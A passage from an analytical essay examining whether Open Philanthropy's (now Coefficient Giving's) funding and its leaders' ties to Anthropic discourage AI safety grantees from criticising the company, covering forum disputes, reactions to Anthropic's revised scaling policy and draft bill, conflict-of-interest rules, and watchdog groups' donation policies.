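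The commenter doubted that the Center for AI Safety would have published its 2023 statement on extinction risk if its director, Dan Hendrycks, had been closer to Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought Hendrycks would have had to defend the idea in a document of at least ten pages, among people who did not encourage that kind of boldness.

The commenter also claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers. As the commenter understood it, the funder thought the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm. The commenter said this had become less severe over time, and allowed that some of the gatekeeping might have been useful. The account names none of the blocked projects, so nobody can judge whether those people were too inexperienced. It also concerns access to policymakers in general, and stopping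 a clumsy meeting in Congress might help either Anthropic or efforts to regulate it.

Pressure of this kind would show up in emails and comments on drafts, and it could affect people who have never taken the funder's money. The Open Philanthropy employee who was unsure about PauseAI gave a rare public example of what the advice can sound like. Control AI, a campaign group, had been attacking responsible scaling policies. The employee thought the group should have argued more that the policies were insufficient and less that they were counterproductive "safety-washing", an argument that might discourage companies from adopting them. The employee had discussed this privately with the person who asked.

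The advice is polite and quite possibly correct, but following it would have turned an attack on Anthropic's approach, which Karnofsky had helped to develop, into a request for more of that approach. Between fellow campaigners, this would be an ordinary disagreement about tactics, but a small group may treat advice from someone at the field's largest funder as a condition of funding, whatever the speaker intended.

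### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser responded to many of these complaints in November 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, six months after he left Anthropic's board. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined most opportunities, often because it was the wrong funder or had other priorities that quarter, and that most guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He added that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

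He also said that the companies were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions, and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. He said several grantees did so regularly, and he later posted examples, but he thought it "happens too infrequently". Groups funded on his team's advice also regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose.

These statements help grantees, because a director whose grant came up for renewal after a harsh report could quote them back to him. But they don't rule out subtler pressure. Habryka never claimed that all criticism was unwelcome, and criticizing "specific reckless behaviors" is narrower than arguing that a company should shut down.

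Muehlhauser also acknowledged that some organisations might prefer money from funders without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies. Habryka believed METR and the Alignment Research Center, a research group founded by Paul Christiano, had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. He thought they had therefore taken a large share of other donors' money, which left the remaining groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

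The discussion that followed showed why people read so much into the funder's wording. Muehlhauser had written that his team regularly recommended conservative-leaning AI policy work to "several funders". A reader asked whether it was significant that he had not named Good Ventures. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some of that work, though he called the limits fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed. He added that other donors had millions of dollars available and that the real shortage was of promising groups.

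The reader had correctly inferred a restriction from an omission. Grantees who have to read statements this way will also infer restrictions that don't exist.

Habryka responded that Good Ventures still provided at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, a figure Muehlhauser rejected. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its own critics. His best guess was that Good Ventures was less tolerant, and that someone who publicly criticised Moskovitz could lose a grant.

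### The donor's reputation and politics

Habryka attributed this mostly to Moskovitz's concern for his public standing and his role as a major Democratic Party donor, rather than to Anthropic. By that explanation, PauseAI US would go unfunded for holding protests, and a conservative group for being conservative.

The main evidence is Good Ventures' withdrawal from several causes in 2024. It announced that it would leave areas amounting to less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants and, by default, not enter new ones. The announcement did not name the areas, so forum users pieced together a list, which included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, human genetic engineering, right-leaning policy work and the rationality community centred on LessWrong. Good Ventures also did not plan to fund research on the moral status of AI systems, a new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted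 to explore. Habryka said several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed to him that a group working in one of these areas could lose funding for everything else it did.

Moskovitz discussed the decision at length on the EA Forum, where his comments now appear as anonymous because he deleted his account. He objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, since each controversial grant also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which were more limited than his money. For example, people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 Good Ventures had made a grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin.

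In 2025 Habryka repeated his version on a podcast, which Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton introduced in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He said that from around mid-2023 or early 2024, a project had to pose an *obviously* low risk to Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response.

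Some listeners thought this was unfair to Moskovitz. One commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, who admitted to knowing little of the background, believed that Moskovitz's main objection was moral and that he did not want to be responsible for supporting views on race that he found abhorrent. Moskovitz's own comments give this some support, since he wrote that he was tired of finding out he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. His motive matters a great deal in judging his character, but either motive leaves a grantee about as unsure of what will end her funding.

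Moskovitz accepted Habryka's reading of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt and wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce. But he told another commenter that he would choose to be "less legible", because every explanation gave people something new to attack. His reluctance to explain is understandable after a thread of well over a hundred comments, but it leaves grantees with even more to guess at. The chilling effect he acknowledged came from his decisions about which causes to fund, and nobody in that exchange tied it to criticism of AI companies.

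The political limits were never absolute. Good Ventures kept funding the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in Democratic and Republican congressional offices. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on the moral status of AI systems and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

### Telling concern for reputation from protection of Anthropic

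The list of abandoned causes fits the reputation explanation much better, because Anthropic gains nothing when a shrimp charity loses its grant. With its 2023 exit grant to Lightcone, Open Philanthropy kept paying for LessWrong, where people regularly attack Anthropic, but stopped paying for Lightcone's other projects. A funder trying to shield Anthropic would have had more reason to drop LessWrong.

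The timing also counts against blaming staff ties. Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024, the year Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff and Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board. Habryka said in the discussion of the podcast that an Open Philanthropy still run by Karnofsky would probably be good for the world. Another commenter, who had read through about four years of grants, thought nearly all those likely to help with superintelligence were made before Karnofsky left. If his marriage had steered the money, critics of the funder should remember his time in charge as the worst period.

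Moskovitz and Tuna still owned their Anthropic shares throughout 2024, which limits this argument. The later changes at Good Ventures also don't explain Elmore's refusal, which she dates to 2023, when Karnofsky was still on the staff and Muehlhauser was an Anthropic director.

The two explanations also overlap. A donor who dislikes public quarrels will particularly dislike quarrels with his friends, and after 2023 he had many more friends at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Habryka's claim that OpenAI was a safe target while Anthropic was slightly risky therefore fits both. To separate them, one needs cases in which they predict different decisions:

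| Case | If the motive is reputation and party politics | If the motive is protecting Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A respected think tank argues soberly that Anthropic should stop training new models | It keeps its funding | It loses funding or never gets any |
| A rowdy protest group targets only OpenAI | The funder stays away | The funder has no objection |
| A conservative group praises Anthropic's approach to safety | Good Ventures hesitates | Good Ventures is keen |
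| Good Ventures turns down a harsh critic of Anthropic | Staff recommend the critic to other donors | Staff let the matter drop |
| Anthropic becomes unpopular with Democrats | Its critics find it easier to get money | Nothing changes for its critics |

One such decision would prove little, but a dozen would be informative, especially if they involved pairs of groups that had similar records but criticized different targets.

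Coefficient Giving already has the information for the fourth case. Muehlhauser said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy advised more than twenty other donors, and that if his team liked a project that did not suit Good Ventures, it would recommend the project to them. The organisation could publish how many critics of AI companies it had referred to other donors, and how many of them received money, without naming applicants. If it recommended PauseAI US to another donor in 2023, that would largely answer Elmore.

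## What grantees have said in public about OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that several grantees regularly criticised AI companies, and some EA Forum readers doubted him. Around the turn of the year, he posted 32 links to examples that a colleague had collected. He called them a "convenience sample", meaning that the colleague had taken examples that were easy to find rather than searching systematically.

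### The 32 examples

Twenty-nine of the links lead to posts on X. The other three lead to a blog post, an open letter that several grantees signed, and the Future of Life Institute's 2024 scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, for which several grantees were graders.

A reader soon asked whether some of these people were grantees. Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and Muehlhauser confirmed that Open Philanthropy had never funded it. He called their inclusion a mistake and instead offered a critical post by another grantee, Matt Reardon. The reader also asked about Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center. Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and might do so again. But the centre had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a while, so Neyman may have had no grant to lose when he wrote his post.

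Four Open Philanthropy staff members wrote six of the posts on X. Without those and the two from Vox, 21 posts by 12 people remain. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI, wrote six of the 21. The other 11 people include a law professor, a RAND researcher and Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer.

All 29 posts came from personal accounts. The scorecard is the only entry that an organisation published, and its graders gave their own opinions. The list therefore has no example of a grantee organisation criticising a company in its own name. That is probably riskier than posting from a personal account, because the organisation applies for the next grant. The distinction matters less for Gleave and Hashim, since few funders would separate their posts from the groups they run.

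The ID number of each post on X includes the time it was posted, so anyone can date the posts from their URLs. The 29 posts run from 12 February to 27 December 2024, but 22 of them fall within a 23-day period.

| Period in 2024 | Posts | AI news at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 17–29 May | 10 | OpenAI's agreements with departing staff; resignations from its safety team |
| 4–6 June | 3 | The open letter, in which AI company employees asked for freedom to criticise |
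| 25 September–1 October | 9 | OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control; the veto of a Californian AI safety bill |
| Rest of the year | 7 | Various |

Muehlhauser listed only links, without saying which company each post was about. Only one entry has Anthropic in its title, a review by the researcher Stephen Casper of the company's attempts to find concepts inside its models. It criticizes Anthropic's science, which is a safer subject than the company's honesty or its right to build AI. Most of the other posts are probably about OpenAI, since the two biggest clusters coincide with bad news about it. But OpenAI also gave critics much more to write about that year than Anthropic did.

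The list disproves the crudest version of the charge, that nobody who takes Open Philanthropy's money dares to criticise an AI company. The funder's own staff joined in, which suggests that it tolerated such criticism. Coefficient Giving was still the primary funder of Hashim's outlet in 2026, two years after his posts.

The list of 12 critics is accurate, but it can't be used to estimate how often grantees held back. By Muehlhauser's account, Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it, so the 12 are a small fraction of them. The rest may have been afraid, busy, or not on X.

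### A fairer comparison

Someone who wanted to know whether the funder's ties protect Anthropic would need to compare four things. They would find events in which OpenAI and Anthropic behaved in similar ways, then record how many funded groups and how many unfunded groups criticised each company. The measure would be:

(funded on Anthropic − funded on OpenAI) − (unfunded on Anthropic − unfunded on OpenAI)

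Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Share of groups that criticised | Anthropic | OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded groups | 40% | 80% | −40 points |
| Unfunded groups | 60% | 70% | −10 points |

The result is −40 − (−10), or −30 points. Funded and unfunded groups were both gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI, but the gap was 30 points larger among the funded ones. The calculation compares each group's treatment of the two companies because funded groups may be milder about everybody. It then subtracts the unfunded groups' gap, since Anthropic may have behaved better.

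That second correction works only if funded and unfunded groups care about the same conduct. Suppose most funded groups test models and most unfunded groups campaign against building them. If Anthropic is unusually open about its tests, the testers will be kinder to it but the campaigners will not, whoever pays them. The two companies' conduct can differ a lot. Even the 2025 post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* conceded that Anthropic had mostly avoided scandals, at a time when OpenAI had reportedly cut its safety testing from months to days.

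Shared beliefs and the selection of grantees could also produce a negative result, even if every group said exactly what it believed. Following the same group before and after it gains or loses a grant would partly address this problem, though a group that has just lost its funding may have a grudge.

The measure would also miss some real effects. If the money made groups equally timid about both companies, the two gaps would match and the result would be zero. Habryka said grantees avoid only the most fundamental criticisms. A simple count wouldn't show this, so researchers would have to score how fundamental each criticism was. They should count endorsements too. For example, critics complained in 2025 that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy had long funded, was still recommending that engineers join Anthropic.

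One event would not be enough. With ten groups of each kind, the invented result of −30 points would have a standard error of about 29 points if the four percentages varied independently, so chance could easily explain it. Ten comparable, independent events might reduce the standard error to about 9 points.

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard is the closest to suitable data, because the same graders assessed both companies. In 2024 they gave Anthropic a C, the best mark of any company, and OpenAI a D+. If Open Philanthropy's grantees put Anthropic further ahead of OpenAI than the other graders did, that would be weak evidence for the charge. But there were only seven graders, so one unusual opinion could change the answer.

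### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic did similar things within a short time of each other. Piper reported for Vox on 17 May that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, often worth a great deal. Altman apologised, and OpenAI soon began releasing former staff from the agreements.

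Grantees seem to have reacted at once to Piper's report. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher on Muehlhauser's list, posted the day it came out, and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours the day after. Gleave and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs another research group, followed within a week. Given the timing, the posts were probably about the agreements, although the leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI had also just resigned. On 4 June several grantees signed the open letter, which asked all AI companies to stop using such agreements to suppress concerns about risk.

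At the end of June, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also asked people to sign agreements not to criticise it, and to keep those agreements secret. An Anthropic co-founder replied that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns, and that he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic, answered that his agreement explicitly said he could not mention it.

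Nanda, whom Open Philanthropy counted as a grantee, publicly contradicted one of Anthropic's founders about a matter of honesty. This is better evidence of independence than most items on Muehlhauser's list, and Muehlhauser's colleague missed it. It is weaker evidence of courage, because Nanda worked at Google DeepMind and did not depend on grants for a living.

The list has ten posts on X from the last two weeks of May but none between 7 June and 21 August, when Anthropic's agreements came to light. OpenAI had threatened to take away people's shares and its conduct made headlines around the world, whereas Anthropic had put its clauses in severance agreements. These differences may explain the gap, though a sceptic could read it as grantees attacking OpenAI and sparing Anthropic. The colleague overlooked Nanda's reply and may have overlooked others.

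The comparison includes almost no one without Open Philanthropy funding, so the formula would give a meaningless number. Piper, whose employer had no Open Philanthropy money, exposed OpenAI. Habryka exposed Anthropic, but he is hard to classify because Lightcone's last grants dated from 2023 and part of that money may still have been paying for LessWrong.

### Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause

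In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explained in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy implied Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise, along with its commitment to defences strong enough to prevent governments from stealing its models, which it now only recommends for the whole industry. It promised instead a public assessment of its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding.

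*Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* (Landymore) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) took "significant responsibility" for the change, which he had spent about a year pushing for. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He also thought the old rules were distorting Anthropic's assessments, because staff were under pressure to conclude that a model had not reached a dangerous level.

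This should be a good test of whether Anthropic's friends will criticize it, because Anthropic loosened a safety commitment, but Karnofsky's role made the test awkward for grantees.

| Who responded | Relationship with the funder | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a policy research group | GovAI is a long-standing grantee | Negative at first, then more positive |
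| Chris Painter of METR | METR had mostly avoided its money, by Habryka's account | Anthropic is in "triage mode" |
| Oliver Habryka of Lightcone | Former grantee | Anthropic broke a promise |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI | MIRI is a former grantee | The policy was always empty |

Williams and Freund were giving their own views, not GovAI's. Their post linked to GovAI's policy on conflicts of interest but did not name GovAI's funders. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought Anthropic was now more likely to release models that posed unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought a pause was likely, and the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without similar ones. They decided it was better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would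 not honour.

They still had serious complaints. They said Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also directly criticized both Anthropic and Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. They quoted his remark that sufficient regulation did not look likely, and replied that by Anthropic's own reasoning the company should campaign harder for regulation.

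Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quoted Painter, who had seen an early draft. He took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do. METR had reason to care how people judged the policy, because it had developed the original idea with Karnofsky in 2023.

Habryka was much angrier in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found reasonable and consistent over the years. Another commenter disagreed about Karnofsky, citing his earlier paper in favour of commitments to delay a model if safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky answered that he had always meant such commitments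 to lead to regulation, and had said they could contain escape clauses.

Yudkowsky said that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. Mowshowitz (2026) collected these reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* and agreed that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. People well beyond LessWrong had also believed the policy was binding. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, the institute's co-director Sarah Myers West described the old pledge as a commitment to stop building if the models outgrew the company's ability to control them.

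The two former grantees were harsher than the two researchers at a current one, as would be expected if the charge against the funder were true. Williams and Freund mixed praise with criticism and left open whether the change would do good overall, which is what Habryka had said a prudent grantee would do. But policy researchers often write this way about everyone. Yudkowsky and Habryka had also distrusted Anthropic for years, and MIRI's leaders want AI development to stop. Their opinions of the company could explain both why they were harsh and why they no longer fitted in with the funder.

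The event was also a weaker test of shared beliefs than it first appeared. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a careful company achieves nothing by stopping alone, which many people in the field already believed. A grantee who accepted the new policy might have sincerely agreed with that argument, even though the result suited Anthropic.

Past work, as well as money, could make people reluctant to call the policy a failure. In the discussion on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka guessed that about 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding had gone into plans built around such commitments and the tests that would trigger them. Others thought this was too high, and a METR employee denied that METR had drawn much experienced talent away from other safety work. Still, anyone who had spent three years on such a plan had a personal reason to hope that the new version was an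 improvement.

One commenter there was astonished that people had written so much about the change without mentioning the money that Amodei and Karnofsky stood to make from Anthropic. The commenter blamed LessWrong's custom of attacking arguments and not people. If that is right, the custom kept even people with no grant to lose from discussing an obvious conflict of interest.

No OpenAI event offers a good comparison. The closest came in April 2025, when OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's old policy already contained a similar clause, so critics had less reason to object to OpenAI's change. It is therefore unclear whether Williams and Freund would have responded as mildly to an equivalent retreat by OpenAI.

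Anthropic (2026) has since revised the policy four more times, most recently in July. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety measures could keep up. In April Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost to itself. It is too early to know whether this pause qualifies. The old policy implied a broader pause that covered developing models as well as releasing them.

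### Grantees and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026

In the clearest recent case, a grantee attacked Anthropic over a law the company wanted. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would have let the government block a model only to prevent an imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Even then, officials would have had to persuade a federal court. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws.

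Hashim wrote in Transformer that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. The draft would let inspectors of AI models certify themselves and make a dangerous model much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected inspectors to compete by offering the least demanding inspection at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Within days, Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the draft's part about state laws.

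Transformer depends on Coefficient Giving's funding, so Hashim's article is strong evidence against the idea that this funding keeps grantees silent about Anthropic. He attacked the company on his publication's behalf, over an issue of great commercial and political importance to it, while the criticism could still change the outcome.

Amodei replied to Calvin about the criticism, Mowshowitz (2026) noted. His post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also covers METR's questions about the method behind Anthropic's risk reports. Amodei was defending Anthropic's record more widely that month, and *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported his claim that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. Critics with and without funding from Coefficient Giving were now making many of the same complaints.

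Hashim's objections are still of the kind that Habryka thought a grantee could safely make, since they concern a specific bill and not whether Anthropic should exist. On 18 November, ahead of the company's public offering, *The MisAnthropic Statement* made a more basic attack, declaring that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

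The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed. It received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, so it is at least a former grantee. It was also speaking in its own name as an organisation, which Muehlhauser's list had lacked. Its signature would be stronger evidence if it still depended on Coefficient Giving, but the earlier grants do not establish that.

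Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also signed. The next day, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argued that anyone who builds a technology that might kill everyone, on the grounds that others would build it less safely, has a duty to do everything possible to change that situation, and that Anthropic's leaders had not done so. He complained that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him whether AI could kill all humans.

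Any heads of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees who did not sign the statement may have had reasons other than fear for their grants. The statement accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power", which many people who worry about AI would consider unfair. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, pointed out that the signatories included Beff Jezos, the online name of Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI development to go faster. A researcher could decline to sign because they didn't want their name beside his.

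Open Philanthropy's staff had also given some encouragement to people with views like Soares's. In 2025 Muehlhauser wrote, in a personal capacity, that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should argue that view loudly and repeatedly. He said his own view, before allowing for what other experts think, had long been that it probably would under anything like current conditions. A grantee could take that as permission to say that nobody should build superintelligence, but it is less clear that the permission extended to saying that Anthropic's founders had misled people.

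### The survey nobody has done

No published survey or study has measured self-censorship among AI safety groups, for example by asking a representative sample of grantees whether they ever withheld criticism of OpenAI or Anthropic because they feared for their funding. The evidence consists of individual complaints, such as Habryka's, and counterexamples, such as Hashim's.

Asking directly might not work, because someone who is afraid to criticise Anthropic may also be afraid to admit it on a form. Social scientists use list experiments to estimate how many people would agree with a sensitive statement without anyone having to admit it individually. A researcher would give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half would get the same four plus a fifth, "I have held back criticism of Anthropic because of my funding." If the first half's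 answers averaged 2.0 and the second half's averaged 2.2, the researcher would estimate that about 20 per cent of respondents had held back.

The field may be too small for this. With 300 respondents whose answers typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points either way. An estimate of 20 per cent would then be consistent with no self-censorship, or with more than two in five people holding back. An outside researcher might learn more by promising confidentiality to a few dozen directors and asking to see what they cut from their drafts.

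## Recusal, disclosure and donation rules

Nobody has measured how much criticism grantees hold back, so anyone seeking reassurance has to look at the rules the funder and its grantees have set for themselves. Coefficient Giving has a procedure for staff with conflicts of interest. Its grantees differ widely in whose money they accept and what they tell readers about it.

### The funder's procedure

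Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is the public summary of an internal document. It applies to all "team members", with extra duties for those who investigate or recommend grants:

1. Each investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants. It includes relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially. They have to update it at least once a year.
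2. The legal team reviews the list with the organisation's leaders, and sometimes with the investigator, and recommends what to do about each conflict.
3. The investigator may only have to tell the other people who approve the grant. In more serious cases an independent reviewer evaluates it, or the investigator withdraws altogether.
4. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict.

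The response to a conflict of interest depends on how strong the conflict is, how biased the decision might be or look, and whether anyone else could reasonably review the grant. The last condition matters because the field is small and most of its experts know one another. Telling the other approvers about a conflict is a weak safeguard now that only one person besides the investigator has to actively approve a grant.

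An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy described a list of "material conflicts", prepared by the lawyers, that required the investigator to take certain steps. Under the current version, the lawyers recommend measures, and investigators must still carry out any that are required. Coefficient Giving has also added a passage discouraging staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees. That passage would not have covered Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board, because Anthropic is not a nonprofit, but he would still have had to report the seat as a conflict.

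The earlier version gave examples, such as a grantee whose executive is married to a member of staff, or an investigator handling a grant to a friend. All of them involve someone connected to the staff getting money, a job or a favour. The charge about Anthropic is nearly the reverse, that the funder might refuse money to people who criticise its friends. Suppose an investigator's close friend works at Anthropic, and a group that wants to shut the company down applies for a grant. The friend isn't asking for anything, so the investigator might not think to disclose the friendship. Investigators are supposed to disclose "any other interests" that could cause a conflict, which is broad enough to cover this case, but Coefficient Giving could ask them directly to list their ties to companies that applicants criticise.

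The investment rules also apply to staff, who may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list or trade on confidential information that could move a price. The public summary does not include the list, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is on it. Because the ban covers selling as well as buying, an employee who already owned shares in a restricted company might have to keep them.

None of the published rules covers the donors' own holdings. Moskovitz and Tuna can turn down a grant through Good Ventures, but the rules, as Coefficient Giving summarizes them, do not require the two to list their investments or friendships or to recuse themselves from decisions. They gave away their Anthropic stake by choice. Some foundations' rules cover more people. Margaret A. Cargill Philanthropies' *Conflict of Interest Policy*, for example, binds directors, committee members and board-appointed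 advisers as well as employees. Coefficient Giving's narrower rules will matter more if Anthropic's staff start giving through its funds, because they would have a more obvious conflict of interest than anyone the rules now cover.

### What outsiders can no longer check

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy published relevant relationships alongside its grants. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that it generally stopped that month, five months after it announced the OpenAI grant, and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the basic case for a grant. It said it made the change because some disclosures seemed to "unnecessarily infringe" on the privacy of its staff and grantees.

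Privacy is a decent reason for the change, since a researcher who applies for money has not agreed to have her friendships or love life described on a funder's website. But the change also removed disclosures about former employers and professional ties, which are much less intimate. Outsiders now can't check whether the procedure works, because they can't see whether an investigator had a connection to an applicant, whether the lawyers asked for a recusal, or whether one happened. For example, they can't tell which grants affecting Anthropic, if any, Muehlhauser withdrew from while he was a director.

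Open Philanthropy named Nick Beckstead as the investigator on its page for four early grants to Redwood Research. A reader could search for links between Beckstead and Redwood, but finding none would not show that none existed.

According to *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, let relatively few conflicts block a grant or force a complete recusal. The fund aimed to be very open about conflicts, partly to compensate. Open Philanthropy was also lenient, but it gave up most of the openness. Its reason for leniency was similar, as it thought that ruling out people its staff knew would make it miss some of its best grants.

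*Criticism thread*, a post inviting complaints about Open Philanthropy, reports that Moskovitz once likened the EA Forum to an appeals board for the funder's conflicts of interest. It also notes that the forum had few specific criticisms of the funder. Forum users can hardly appeal a decision if they don't know who made it or what ties that person had.

### Whose money the watchdogs take

METR, which tests AI models and investigates incidents, has the strictest donation rules of the groups considered here, and has tightened them. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal that METR was open to gifts from AI companies' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from the companies, their executives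 and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that in practice it was stricter still. It now bars donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies.

The ban is expensive because it came just as Anthropic's employees were getting rich. Barnes wrote that METR competes with AI companies for researchers and that fundraising limits how many it can hire. But under the old rule, a group with a $20 million budget could have taken $9 million from the staff of companies it tests, and would have struggled to survive without that money.

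METR got its first large institutional funding from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organiser. It now names among its supporters:

- foundations, including Pew, Packard, Schmidt Sciences and Sijbrandij
- individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm
- the AI Security Institute, a British government body
- pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

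METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does not name Coefficient Giving among its funders, though its list ends with "many others". METR therefore shows that a prominent safety group can raise money without visibly relying on the largest funder.

METR is still not fully independent of AI companies. They give it a significant amount of free model use, which they could withdraw. METR bars donations from their employees but not from their investors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Tallinn, who backed Anthropic in 2021. Donors can also give through a website that passes their gifts on in batches, so METR presumably relies to some extent on AI company staff to obey the rule. The rule also doesn't cover advice. Karnofsky was once an unpaid adviser to METR, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, which also discloses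 his marriage and his financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, avoided Open Philanthropy for a different reason. It had accepted $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million over two years that November. By 2024, according to Habryka, it was no longer getting the funder's money because of a personal conflict of interest between its founder, Paul Christiano, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. The funder's procedure was designed for ordinary conflicts like this, and another reviewer could in principle have handled the application. Staying away avoided the conflict entirely, but it meant competing with other groups for limited money from other funders.

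Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, thinks companies should pay for evaluations. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally charges them a market rate, but refuses payment that depends on the result and accepts no other grants or investments from them. It also recuses staff who have a financial interest in the company under evaluation. Accountants audit companies on similar terms. Fees can make an evaluator less dependent on philanthropists, but a company that dislikes one report can hire someone else for the next.

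Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies, according to Transformer. In March 2026 Transformer found no published policy from the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI on gifts from AI companies' employees. Without one, donors and readers have no commitment to hold these groups to, though that doesn't mean the groups accept such gifts.

Transformer combines a donation ban with disclosure. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses money from companies that build the most advanced AI and from their employees. Where Transformer discussed Coefficient Giving in the same article, it disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, which is much more useful to readers than a list of donors on another page. It initially left out that Longview had donated to Tarbell, and added this a few days after publication. Disclosure lets readers allow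 for the funding when they judge an article, but Transformer's editor still has to worry about losing it.

### Redwood and the OpenAI breach

Redwood Research has depended on Coefficient Giving's money from early on. Open Philanthropy granted it $9.42 million in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. Another $1.1 million in 2025 paid for work with outside researchers. The $36 million grant in November 2025 was larger than all of these combined.

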